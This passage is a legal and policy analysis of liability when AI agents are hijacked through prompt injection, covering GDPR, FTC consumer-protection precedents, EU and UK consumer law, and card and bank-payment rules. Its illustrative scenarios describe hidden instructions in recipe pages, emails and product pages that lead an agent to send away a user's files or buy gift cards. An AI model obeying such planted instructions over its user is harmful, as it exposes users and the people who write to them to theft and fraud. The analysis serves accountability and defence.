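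Organisations normally have to inform people whose data they obtain from someone else. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people don't know an organisation is using their information and so can't exercise their rights. The GDPR excuses a company from informing people individually when this would take disproportionate effort, and a provider would surely invoke that exception for everyone who has ever written to its customers.

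The user usually has no duties under the GDPR, because it exempts purely personal or household activities. This exemption is fairly narrow. It doesn't cover a freelance bookkeeper who links an inbox full of clients' invoices, and in *Ryneš* (2014) the EU's Court of Justice held that it didn't cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. Nor does it cover companies that supply the means for household activities, so the sister might have a complaint under the GDPR against the provider, even though she has none against the user.

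### What regulators did in late 2026

Regulators have begun to consider people outside the agreement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads EU supervision of several large technology companies, reported on 4 December that some of them had planned to train AI models on private messages accessed through agents and similar tools. They committed not to after it objected. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training a serious intrusion for "users and non-users" and notes that people who write to an agent's user are likely to know nothing about the agent. The statement covers only training, and the regulator is still assessing other problems with agents. A commitment not to train on the sister's letter would not stop an attacker from stealing it.

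The ICO made a similar point when Meta brought its agent to the UK in November. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, wrote that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. He didn't explain how someone who has never used Muse could control what it does with a letter they sent to a friend who uses it. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme.

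It is also unsettled which company is responsible for what. The law puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* explains that the AEPD treats an agent as a technical means, so the organisation that deploys it remains responsible. That is clear enough when a company runs an agent on its own customers' data, but less so when a private person gives the orders and the provider designs the system that carries them out. The ICO asked companies to submit evidence by 20 November on agent security and on who counts as the controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The answers will inform a statutory code.

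### The duty to keep data secure

Under the GDPR, organisations must protect the personal data they handle with technical and organisational measures that suit the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. This duty applies whichever legal basis a company relies on, so a user who knows about prompt injection and agrees to let an agent read her mail does not release the provider from it. The ICO's January report confirms that the duty covers any personal information an agent handles. It also says that members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern agents themselves, so it stresses suppliers' responsibility to provide systems that suit their customers.

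A provider also cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

The duty doesn't require perfect security, which no provider of agents could deliver. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that an organisation's security measures were inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove they were appropriate. A provider might well be able to prove this if a new kind of injection got past good filters and tight limits on what the agent could reach. It would be much harder for a provider that had known for months about a way to steal files and could have closed it. A provider that gives an agent all three of the abilities in the AEPD's rule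 would have to explain why it fell short of what a regulator regards as the minimum.

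## When a warning is misleading or the practice unfair

Data protection law covers how a provider handles personal information, while consumer protection law covers how it sells the agent. A provider can break consumer protection law even if its help pages are accurate, because its advertising may mislead customers or the agent may expose them to a harm they could not realistically avoid.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair practices. The tests for deception and unfairness are separate, so a company can pass one and fail the other.

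### Deception

The FTC's policy statement on deception (1983) sets out a three-part test. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers. Those consumers must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, so a company isn't liable for every outlandish misreading. The statement, omission or practice must also be material, meaning likely to affect what someone buys or does. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone was actually injured, as Fair (2019), then an FTC lawyer, explains in an outline of the law.

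OpenAI could defend its promise to users of dots, "You're always in control", as true, since they can restrict a dot and pause it at any time. But under the FTC's statement, a seller whose words convey two reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection could reasonably take "always in control" to mean that the dot follows only her orders. OpenAI could also call the phrase puffery, obvious exaggeration that the FTC generally leaves alone. That defence seems weaker, because control is a fairly specific promise, and a buyer who is nervous about giving software access to her inbox will care about it.

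OpenAI could then point to its help pages, where it admits the weakness. The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, and it warns in its statement that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may only glance at the headline. Small print and formulaic disclaimers can fail for the same reason. A help page would probably be less effective than small print because it is not part of the advertisement. A clear warning on the permission screen may also come too late for a customer who subscribed because of the headline, since a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth.

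Before finding a phrase on a launch page misleading, the FTC would read the rest of the page, consider how prominent any qualification was, and perhaps want a survey of what people took the phrase to mean. It also judges a claim aimed at a particular group by that group's knowledge. So OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label on internet access for Codex would be hard to challenge as misleading, since Codex is aimed at developers, who know more about software than most people who want an agent to help with email.

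A provider that promised nothing about control would be in a stronger position. The FTC accepts that some omissions aren't deceptive, even when the missing information would have helped people. But it also holds that selling a product implies it is fit for its purpose, and it lists selling "systematically defective" products without adequate disclosure as an example of deception. An agent sold to answer email has to read messages from strangers, and it may obey a few of them. Whether that makes it unfit for the job probably depends on how often it happens and on what buyers expect.

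### The Sears case

The FTC's 2009 case against Sears Holdings is the closest precedent for a true warning in the wrong place. Sears invited visitors to its shopping websites to join an online community and paid them $10 to install software that would track their "online browsing". The software recorded much more than that phrase suggests, including the contents of shopping carts, online bank statements, prescription records, and the senders and subjects of webmail. Sears disclosed this starting at about the 75th line of a licence agreement shown in a scroll box during installation.

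The FTC argued, without accusing Sears of lying, that the invitation gave a misleading picture and that a disclosure so deep in the agreement did not correct it. Under the settlement, Sears had to destroy the data. Before installing any tracking software in future, it also had to explain what the software collected on a screen separate from the licence agreement, then get the user's consent through a button that wasn't selected in advance.

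People who installed the Sears software had clicked to accept a truthful agreement, just as users of an agent may have accepted terms that link to a safety page. A warning on a help page is arguably even less visible than Sears's, because users can finish the installation without opening the page.

Sears's software did what Sears designed it to do, to every participant. A provider, by contrast, tries to stop prompt injection and knows only that some customers will suffer from it. Providers also discuss the danger openly in blog posts, while Sears had no reason to publicise how much it recorded. A court might therefore consider the agent's weakness less important to the bargain than Sears's recording was. The remedy in the Sears settlement applies to agents more readily than the accusation does, and a provider would meet its terms by showing one sentence about strangers' emails on a separate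 screen before the user links her inbox.

### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if no one said anything misleading. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, the practice must cause a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh. According to the FTC's own history of its unfairness authority, the agency alarmed Congress in the 1970s by expanding its interpretation of unfairness. Congress wrote the cost-benefit test into the statute in 1994. A practice that is likely to cause such an injury qualifies even if it hasn't yet done so.

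Most substantial injuries involve money. A small loss to each of many people can be enough, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. Stolen bank statements should qualify because a criminal can use them for fraud. The sister's letter about her biopsy is a harder case, because the 1980 statement says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC took a broader view in its case against LabMD, a laboratory that had exposed thousands of patients' records, and held that disclosing medical information was an injury in itself. A federal appeals court doubted this early in the case, but in 2018 it struck down the FTC's order for being too vague and did not decide whether disclosure alone is an injury.

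The benefits to be weighed depend on which practice the FTC challenges. Selling agents that can read email has large benefits, including the independence of a man who can't use his hands, but the benefit of selling them without a prominent warning is only a slightly quicker set-up. In its 1980 statement, the FTC accepts that leaving out complex technical data may keep a product's price down. That could excuse a company for not explaining how it measured an attack success rate, but it would hardly excuse leaving out a plain one-sentence warning.

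Providers might also argue that the attacker causes the harm. The hotel company Wyndham made a similar argument after hackers broke into its computers three times. In 2015, a federal appeals court allowed the FTC's case to continue, reasoning that a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even when a criminal causes it more directly.

### HTC and Lenovo

HTC America made Android phones, on which an app needed the user's permission before it could use sensitive functions such as the microphone. HTC installed its own voice recorder, which had this permission but did not check which program was sending it commands. Any other app could start the recorder, even if the user had never given that app permission to use the microphone. In 2013, the FTC charged HTC with unfair security practices, and with deception because its manuals had told users that the phone would notify them when an app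 needed such access.

HTC's recorder had a confused deputy flaw, which David C of the NCSC also sees in language models. An outsider could bypass the user's limits by giving orders to a program she trusted. The deception charge has a modern parallel in Claude's chat app, which did not fully enforce its "Needs approval" setting. A company that offers such a setting promises something about what its software will do.

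The FTC's case against HTC relied on how easily the company could have avoided the problem. A few lines of well-known code would have made the recorder check what was calling it, and HTC had no proper process for handling security reports from outsiders. Prompt injection has no comparable fix, so the case is more relevant to particular flaws that a company could fix but leaves open, such as the one in Claude Cowork. Unlike HTC, however, Anthropic had a reporting programme. The settlement required HTC to release patches, set up a security programme and submit to independent assessments for 20 years.

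Lenovo's case involved VisualDiscovery, an advertising program preinstalled on laptops the company began selling in August 2014. The program showed pop-up advertisements for products similar to those the user was looking at. To do this, it placed itself between the browser and every website, including banks' sites, and replaced the sites' security certificates with its own. It protected its certificate with the same easily guessed password on every laptop. An attacker who worked out the password could intercept encrypted traffic, and the browser would no longer warn users about some fake sites.

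In 2017, Lenovo settled with the FTC and 32 states over a program it had preinstalled on its computers. The FTC had alleged deception, because Lenovo hadn't adequately told buyers what the program did, and had also alleged unfairness. Lenovo paid the states $3.5 million, agreed to get consumers' consent before preinstalling such software, and accepted 20 years of audited security checks.

VisualDiscovery needed broad access to do its ordinary job, and this access created a vulnerability that buyers couldn't see. The same is true of an agent with access to an inbox. But laptop buyers had not asked for VisualDiscovery, and most would have been happier without it, whereas people who subscribe to an agent want it to have access and get a lot in return. The comparison fits better when an email service switches on an agent overnight for all its customers, because they, like the laptop buyers, did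 not ask for it.

The companies also differ in what they knew. According to the FTC, Lenovo missed the weaknesses because it had not properly examined another company's software. OpenAI and Anthropic examine their agents constantly and publish some of what they find. This is evidence of care, but it also means they can't claim they didn't know about the weaknesses.

All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theories. Settlements show what the agency was willing to allege and what a company would accept to end the matter. A provider with Anthropic's or OpenAI's resources might litigate instead.

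### Whether the user could have avoided the harm

A provider's best defence against a charge of unfairness is that the user could have refused. Hardly anyone needs an AI agent to answer email, and someone who wants one can deny it access to her documents folder or approve each message before it is sent. In its 1980 statement, the FTC says it normally relies on consumers to survey the alternatives and reject bad ones, and does not set out to second-guess their choices.

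*Davis v. HSBC Bank Nevada* (2012) also helps the provider. A customer complained that advertisements for a store credit card had not mentioned its annual fee. A federal appeals court applied the FTC's test to his claim under California law and held that he could reasonably have avoided the fee. The advertisements said that other restrictions might apply, and the terms he accepted online disclosed the fee, though he had not read them. A provider could similarly argue that users can reasonably avoid having their inboxes hijacked by reading a help page.

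The user's reply begins with *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988), where the court held that people can reasonably avoid a harm if they have reason to anticipate it and the means to avoid it. Everyone knows that credit cards may carry fees, so Davis had reason to look for one. A person linking her inbox has no similar reason to look for a warning that strangers may be able to give orders to her agent. She also can't watch for trouble later, because the attack happens in a message she never opens. Most participants in *Are You Sure?* missed attacks even on agents they were working with directly. In *Exposure as Distortion*, a note on the FTC's data security cases, Loos (2019) takes the Equifax breach as a sign that consumers are "mostly powerless" to protect sensitive data from hackers.

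The argument that she could have done without the product would also have ruled out the FTC's case against HTC, since every HTC customer could have bought another phone. The 1980 statement concedes that people could avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test what they buy, but considers this too expensive to expect of them. It also says that sellers can prevent consumers from choosing properly by withholding "critical price or performance data." The developers of most agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* had published no internal safety results, so even a diligent shopper could not have compared those agents on safety.

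Both arguments are sound, but for different users. Someone who read a plain warning on the permission screen, with a precaution she could easily take, had reason to anticipate the harm and could have avoided it. Her unfairness case would be weak unless the provider had also neglected its defences. Someone whose provider kept the warning on a help page could have taken the precaution but had no reason to. Nobody could have anticipated a specific flaw that the provider knew about and did not disclose.

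People who write to the user could not have avoided the harm. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) suggests that the law can protect them too. Neovi ran a website that let customers create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account, and fraudsters used it to take money from strangers' accounts. Many victims had never dealt with Neovi, but the court still found its practice unfair and counted the time and trouble victims spent getting their money back as part of the injury. The sister who wrote about her biopsy is in a similar position, though it is harder to count her loss as substantial.

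### Misleading omissions in the EU and the UK

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 fits a misplaced warning more directly. Under the directive, a company misleads consumers by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information or giving it unclearly, ambiguously or too late also counts as leaving it out. The directive also lists a product's risks among the main characteristics that a company must not misrepresent.

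A provider could reply that a phone screen has little room, and the directive takes account of such limits and of whether the company gave the information elsewhere. That would justify putting the attack success rates behind a link, but the provider would find it much harder to argue that the screen had no room for a sentence about strangers' emails. EU law treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed and observant, but in *Compass Banca* (2024) the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair this consumer's judgement, so a provider can't assume a perfectly rational customer who opens every link.

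The directive applies before, during and after a sale, and to companies outside the EU that sell to consumers there, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that interpretations of the directive have also come to treat continuing to use a service as a separate decision. This matters when a customer has given an agent standing permission to act. If a provider learns in March that a shared document can make its agent send away a customer's files, a customer who signed up in January is still deciding whether to keep using it. The provider's silence in March could therefore be misleading even if everything it told her in January was true.

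The directive also has a broader ban on conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' decisions. This ban serves the same purpose as the US ban on unfair practices, but it has no separate test of whether consumers could have avoided the harm. Consumers harmed by unfair practices can seek compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract.

The UK restated similar rules in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025. If a company presents information in a way that the average consumer is unlikely to see, as many help pages do, the information counts as omitted. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide that a company broke the law without going to court. *Free agent?*, a commentary by the law firm Ashurst, explains that the CMA can fine the company up to 10% of its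 global turnover, including for misleading practices. Consumers' private rights to a refund or damages, carried over from older regulations, cover misleading statements but not misleading omissions, so a British user with a complaint about a missing warning would mostly depend on the CMA to act.

### What authorities have done about agents

The FTC's AI cases so far have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about performance. It filed three cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The FTC (2025) sued one seller, Air AI, in August 2025 after a unanimous vote. According to DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI washing case* (2025), the agency alleged that Air AI had deceptively claimed its tool could operate autonomously and let buyers avoid hiring staff. A false claim that an agent is secure would fit the same legal theory, but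 the Air AI case concerned business buyers and earnings, not stolen files.

The trade site Forkast cites a July 2026 Congressional Research Service report that found no federal guidance specifically on AI agents. Forkast adds that the FTC had not yet applied its tools to the behaviour of agents already in use. A discussion draft called the AI AGENT Act would make the FTC the main authority for consumer agents, but Congress has not enacted it. States can also sue under their own consumer protection laws, as 32 did against Lenovo, and many of these laws let individuals sue, which section 5 does not.

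In the best-known American lawsuit about a consumer agent, Amazon won an injunction against Comet, Perplexity's browser, over its shopping agent. A federal appeals court vacated the injunction in August 2026. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, the court held on the evidence before it that the user who directs the agent is the person accessing Amazon's systems for the purposes of the main computer crime statute. This holding doesn't help a provider accused of deceiving its own customers, because whom the agent acts for has no bearing on what the provider told them.

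In the UK, the CMA has concentrated on research and guidance, according to Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*. The main principle of the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), highlighted in Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), is that a business answers for its agent as it would for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The guidance would help a customer if a shop's hijacked agent sent their refund to someone else, but RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that it isn't legally binding.

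Consumer groups have worried more about whose interests agents serve than about who can hijack them. In October 2026, the Consumer Federation of America warned in *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* that agents are ideal for surveillance pricing, in which a seller sets each person's price using what it knows about them.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would turn the 2005 directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, keep the existing rules on misleading omissions, and add a chapter on digital markets. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal is not yet law because the European Parliament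 and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final act enters into force.

Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for consumers. When a consumer first uses such an agent, she would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria she sets, such as a price limit, or let the agent buy without asking. She could change her mind at any time. Legal 500 adds that using an agent would not waive her consumer rights, even if she gave it full autonomy.

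This would help a user whose agent receives a planted instruction to buy something, if she had kept confirmation on. It would not help with the bank statements, because emailing a file to a stranger doesn't form a contract. Article 26 also excludes financial services.

The article is strictest about conflicts of interest. If a merchant pays the provider for proposing a purchase, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if she chose full autonomy. The Commission evidently thinks that some influences on an agent are too serious for a general permission to cover. A stranger's hidden instructions are a worse influence than a merchant's payment, but an agent can't reliably tell when it is following them. It therefore couldn't meet a similar duty to stop and ask in the cases where that duty mattered most.

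A shop might also plant the instructions itself. The proposal bans online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A product page with invisible text telling agents to choose the most expensive model would look ordinary to a human visitor. Such a page arguably manipulates the consumer through her agent, but the ban comes from rules about tricking people. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, identifies this gap in current EU law, which protects consumers from manipulative design but does not protect the agents acting for them.

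Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the European Commission's proposal leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and profit from. She is mainly concerned with addictive features such as autoplay, for which the Commission would largely require an off switch. The Commission considered making companies disable these features by default, but rejected this partly to avoid disrupting business models. She expects the result to resemble cookie banners, with confusing settings and tired users.

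Her article leaves the rules on agents for separate analysis, but the same objection applies to Article 26. Under it, new customers would choose how much freedom to give an agent before seeing it work, and people who find the confirmations tiresome will switch them off. The choice is still worth having, since some agents have offered no such setting. It would be better if the screen also showed customers what a stranger's message could make the agent do when they aren't there to confirm.

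## Who pays when a hijacked agent spends money

A fine for a misleading warning punishes the provider but seldom returns money to the customer. If a hijacked agent has spent her money, her quickest remedy is usually to ask her bank or card company for a refund. Payment laws limit her losses from payments that the law treats as unauthorised. Legislators wrote these laws with thieves and dishonest relatives in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to software that she asked to shop for her.

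Suppose a US user saves a card with her agent and asks it to buy the week's groceries for up to $100. A recipe page the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to buy $900 of gift cards and email the codes to an unfamiliar address. The agent does so, and by the time she sees the charge, the attacker has spent the cards. Nothing in the payment system enforced the $100 limit in her request.

Many people already shop through AI agents. Meta told investors in October that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200 (cited in Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*).

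### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which implements the US Truth in Lending Act, caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's edition of the rule with official comments, *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, defines unauthorised use as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. In that case, the user may not owe even the $50, because an official comment rules out any liability for internet orders that someone without authority places using only the details printed on the card.

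She received no benefit from the gift cards. Whether the agent had authority to buy them is harder to determine, and the regulation leaves that question to state law. Her instructions gave the agent actual authority to buy groceries, not gift cards. But she may have given it apparent authority, which depends on what her conduct led others to believe. Under another comment, a cardholder who gives her card to someone, such as a relative or a coworker, is liable if that person exceeds the authority given, unless she has told the card company that the person may no longer use it.

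Courts have applied this strictly. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot use its fuel card for some flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for others. A federal appeals court held the company liable. In *DBI Architects v. American Express* (2004), an employee had put personal charges on a company account. The court held that the company gave her apparent authority by continuing to pay after its statements had shown the charges. A user who keeps paying her card bill without reading the statements could weaken her position in the same way if her agent is hijacked month after month.

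Another comment favours the user because it includes in unauthorised use a transaction by someone who obtained the card, or "otherwise initiated the transaction", through fraud or robbery. The attacker never had her card number, but he arguably initiated the purchase through fraud.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

A different law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and transfers from a bank account. Under its Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. Apparent authority doesn't count, so it doesn't matter what the gift card shop believed.

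Her maximum loss then depends on how quickly she reports it. She owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card or code was lost or stolen. After that the limit rises to $500, but the increase covers only later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented. If the agent made a single $900 purchase and she reported it after a week, she would still owe no more than $50. If the hijacked agent spent another $900 later that week, she could owe $500. If she still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, there is no limit on what she owes for further losses that a report would have prevented. These rules don't fit the example well, since nobody lost or stole her card.

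Regulation E also has an exception that could leave her with the whole loss. A transfer isn't unauthorised if the person who initiated it "was furnished the access device" (a card, code or other means of getting into the account) by the consumer. The exception ends only when she tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

BankersOnline, an advice site for bank staff, applies the exception to a mother who gave her daughter her card details to pay legal fees and nothing else. The daughter also used the details to get her boyfriend out of jail. The site sides with the bank because the mother furnished the card details, and a limit she gave only to her daughter didn't bind the bank. The user who told her agent to stop at $100 is in much the same position as the mother if the law treats the agent like the daughter.

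### Who made the purchase

An AI agent can't be the person to whom she furnished the card, because the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits "person" to human beings and organisations such as companies. A court would therefore have to attribute the purchase to somebody else, and its decision could reduce her loss from $900 to almost nothing.

| Who made the purchase | Her loss on a credit card | Her loss on a debit card |
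|---|---|---|
| The user, by means of a tool | $900 | $900 |
| The provider, to which she gave the card details | $900 | $900 |
| The attacker | Nothing, or at most $50 | At most $50 for a single purchase |

A bank could argue that the customer made the purchase herself, since the law treats software as its user's instrument. If she had typed the wrong quantity into a shop's website, she couldn't call the order unauthorised, and it makes little difference if a program does the typing for her. But when an attacker hijacks the program, the attacker is the one using it, just as a burglar who types a letter on her typewriter is the one who wrote it.

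The bank could instead treat the provider as the person she furnished with the card, since a provider is an organisation and so fits the definition of a person. Criminals often pose as an employer and email an assistant to ask for gift cards. If the assistant buys them with a card the employer gave him, the employer will struggle to call the purchase unauthorised. The bank would say that the user's agent was tricked in the same way.

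The user would reply that the attacker made the purchase, because he chose the goods, the amount and the address. Her best comparison is with malware on a laptop. If a criminal takes over her computer while she is logged in to her bank and sends himself money, she hasn't furnished him with anything, even though the bank sees the right computer and password. Unlike the assistant, the agent never weighed the attacker's request, and it had no reliable way to distinguish his instruction from hers.

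At least for a credit card, the best reading seems to be that the attacker made the purchase. This agrees with the comment about transactions initiated through fraud, and it keeps the loss with companies that can watch for suspicious spending. A debit card user has a harder case, because the equivalent comment to Regulation E refers to someone who obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud or robbery. The CFPB advised in 2021 that if a scammer tricks a consumer into revealing her login and then uses it, the transfer is unauthorised. But when the scammer persuades her to send the money herself, banks generally treat the payment as authorised. A hijacked agent falls between these cases, because the attacker controls the payment without obtaining the consumer's card or login.

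The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for US retail banks, asks whether consumers keep their protection when an agent exceeds its instructions or an attacker compromises it. For credit cards, it calls the answer "at best, unclear". The association's members have an interest in the question because they would have to pay for many of the refunds. But the paper warns that customers might have to bear the losses, and doesn't argue that they should.

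Banks also have a fairness argument. They didn't design the agent, can't see what it read, and receive a payment request with valid credentials from a service their customer chose to connect. If they must refund every hijacked purchase, they will be insuring AI companies' products without being able to fix them. This is a good reason to let a bank recover its costs from the AI company, but a weaker one for refusing to refund the customer, who can't see what the agent read either.

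Attributing the purchase to the attacker wouldn't help with ordinary mistakes. The white paper gives the example of a consumer who asks for five apples and gets five pounds of them. Nobody attacked that agent, so its user has to argue with the shop or the provider. A mistake and an attack may look identical on a bank statement, so other evidence matters. Under both US laws, the card company or bank has to prove that a payment was authorised, and the comments to Regulation Z suggest comparing a disputed purchase with the customer's usual spending and checking where the goods went. A customer who normally buys groceries and has never sent anything to the delivery address has a stronger case.

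### What banks and regulators have done

Customers may have trouble getting a refund whatever the best reading of the law is. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, a consumer finance article from November 2026, quotes Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag: "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility." It reports that American Express is the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. The article recommends giving the agent a separate account with a small balance, which would have limited the loss in the example regardless of how a court ruled.

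Mastercard and Visa also go beyond the $50 cap and promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, but this promise depends on the same disputed word, "unauthorised". An agent also might not use a card. The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to pay through new systems, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens that track the value of a currency), which may cost merchants less and protect consumers less. An attacker who can give an agent orders could tell it to pay by whichever method is hardest to reverse.

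In January the association reported that federal regulators and most states had not issued specific guidance on consumer payments by agents or indicated that they soon would. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October that banks had already detected personal agents inside customers' accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reported that some agents had attempted transactions that violated bank policy.

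The Payments Association describes liability as unresolved in *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, an industry survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers. The association looks to the Mills Review, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's review of AI in retail finance, for an answer.

### The same purchase in the EU

Suppose the user lives in France, her limit is €100 and the gift cards cost €900. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) treats a payment as authorised only if she consented to it in the way she and her bank agreed. If she didn't, and she reports the payment without undue delay and within 13 months, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day after her report. She may have to bear up to €50 of some losses, such as those from a stolen card.

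PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer must prove who she is in two independent ways, such as with her phone and her fingerprint. For a remote payment, the proof must be tied to a specific amount and a specific payee, so her approval of €100 for a supermarket can't be used to pay €900 to a gift card shop. Banks can skip the check for some low-risk online payments, but only up to €500. If her bank didn't require the check, she owes nothing unless she acted fraudulently.

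An attacker would therefore have trouble completing this purchase without her. Her banking app would probably show her the shop and the €900, and ask for her fingerprint. If she approves the payment without reading the screen, the bank has good evidence that she authorised it. Careless approval is then a bigger danger to her than the hidden instruction, and approval fatigue makes her more likely to approve carelessly.

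The attack could still succeed if the agent can complete the authentication, for example if she has given it her banking password and access to the text messages that carry her security codes. It could also succeed if the provider collects payments under an arrangement she approved once, because those payments may not need a fresh check. Under PSD2, she has eight weeks to claim a refund of a payment started by a seller if she approved no exact amount and the charge exceeds what she could reasonably have expected. If the arrangement fits that rule, she could argue that €900 on a grocery account is more than she could have expected.

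Under PSD2, a bank's record that someone used a customer's card or login, even with valid authentication, isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. The bank has to produce supporting evidence.

### Whether ignoring a warning is gross negligence

Under PSD2, a customer bears the full loss from an unauthorised payment if she caused it by breaking certain duties deliberately or through gross negligence. Those duties include following the bank's terms for using the card or account and taking reasonable steps to protect her security details. The directive describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping the secret code next to the card, where others can easily find it.

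Ignoring an AI provider's general warning about prompt injection shouldn't count as significant carelessness by the customer. She owes these duties to her bank, and they don't include reading the provider's help pages. Millions of people use agents that come with such warnings, and companies advertise those agents for shopping. It would be odd to find a customer significantly careless for using the product as its maker intended.

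A more specific warning could make a difference. Suppose her banking app tells her that an AI agent has asked to pay an unfamiliar shop €900, that gift cards are a common sign of fraud, and that she should check before continuing. If she then gives the agent her security code anyway, the bank has a much better case. Britain's rules on refunding people who are tricked into making bank transfers draw a similar distinction. Customers can lose their refund if they are grossly negligent, which can include ignoring warnings, but the regulator doesn't let banks rely on vague or boilerplate warnings. Those rules don't directly cover someone whose agent was tricked without her knowledge.

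Bank terms may put the user at greater risk than warnings do. If her bank's terms forbid sharing her login with an AI agent and she knowingly shares it anyway, the bank can argue that she broke her duty on purpose. She could answer that the term is disproportionate and therefore not allowed under PSD2, or that sharing the login didn't cause the loss.

American law protects consumers more on this point. Under the official comments to Regulation E, a bank can't increase a consumer's liability because she was negligent, even if she wrote her PIN on her debit card. A US bank therefore couldn't increase her liability by arguing that she carelessly ignored a warning. It would have to show that the payment was authorised or that she had furnished the means of making it.

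The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional deal on it in November 2025, but its rules don't apply yet. The Parliament announced that banks would have to treat a payment as unauthorised if a fraudster initiated or changed it. That wording fits a hijacked agent much better than the old rules do, because a fraudster whose hidden instruction turns a grocery order into gift cards has arguably changed a payment. But the negotiators were mainly thinking of human victims and fake bank employees, so a court would still have to decide whether steering someone's software counts as initiating or changing a payment.

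### The contract with the shop

A refund from the bank doesn't necessarily end the dispute. When a bank reverses a card payment, the shop often loses the money. A shop that has already sent $900 of gift card codes might then claim the price from the user, but it would need a contract with her to do so.

Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" (automated programs) can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act prevents anyone from rejecting a contract merely because such a program made it, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Neither rule makes every order attributable to the software's owner.

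The comments to UETA also treat an electronic agent as its user's tool and make her generally responsible for the results. The shop would rely on this. The user would point out that the comment assumes that she, not a hijacker, was using the tool. The comments also anticipate programs that can learn and act autonomously, and leave courts free to interpret the law accordingly.

Under Section 10, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a shop's automated system can undo the order if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must tell the shop promptly and take reasonable steps to return what she received, and she can't have benefited from it. The parties can't waive this right by contract.

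The right fits someone who types 10 instead of 1, but it fits the $900 purchase badly. She made no mistake in dealing with the shop, and the attacker intended what her agent did. She could argue that if the agent's order counts as hers, its error should too. That argument has some force, because it would be harsh to attribute the order to her but not the error. But most online shops show a final page where a buyer can check the basket, so the shop would reply that it gave the agent a chance to correct the order.

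She can also rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps her more if the shop knew or should have known that something was wrong. A shop that planted the instruction itself could hardly hold her to the order. An honest shop that received a normal-looking order and can't get the cards back has a much stronger case.

### The six banks' warning

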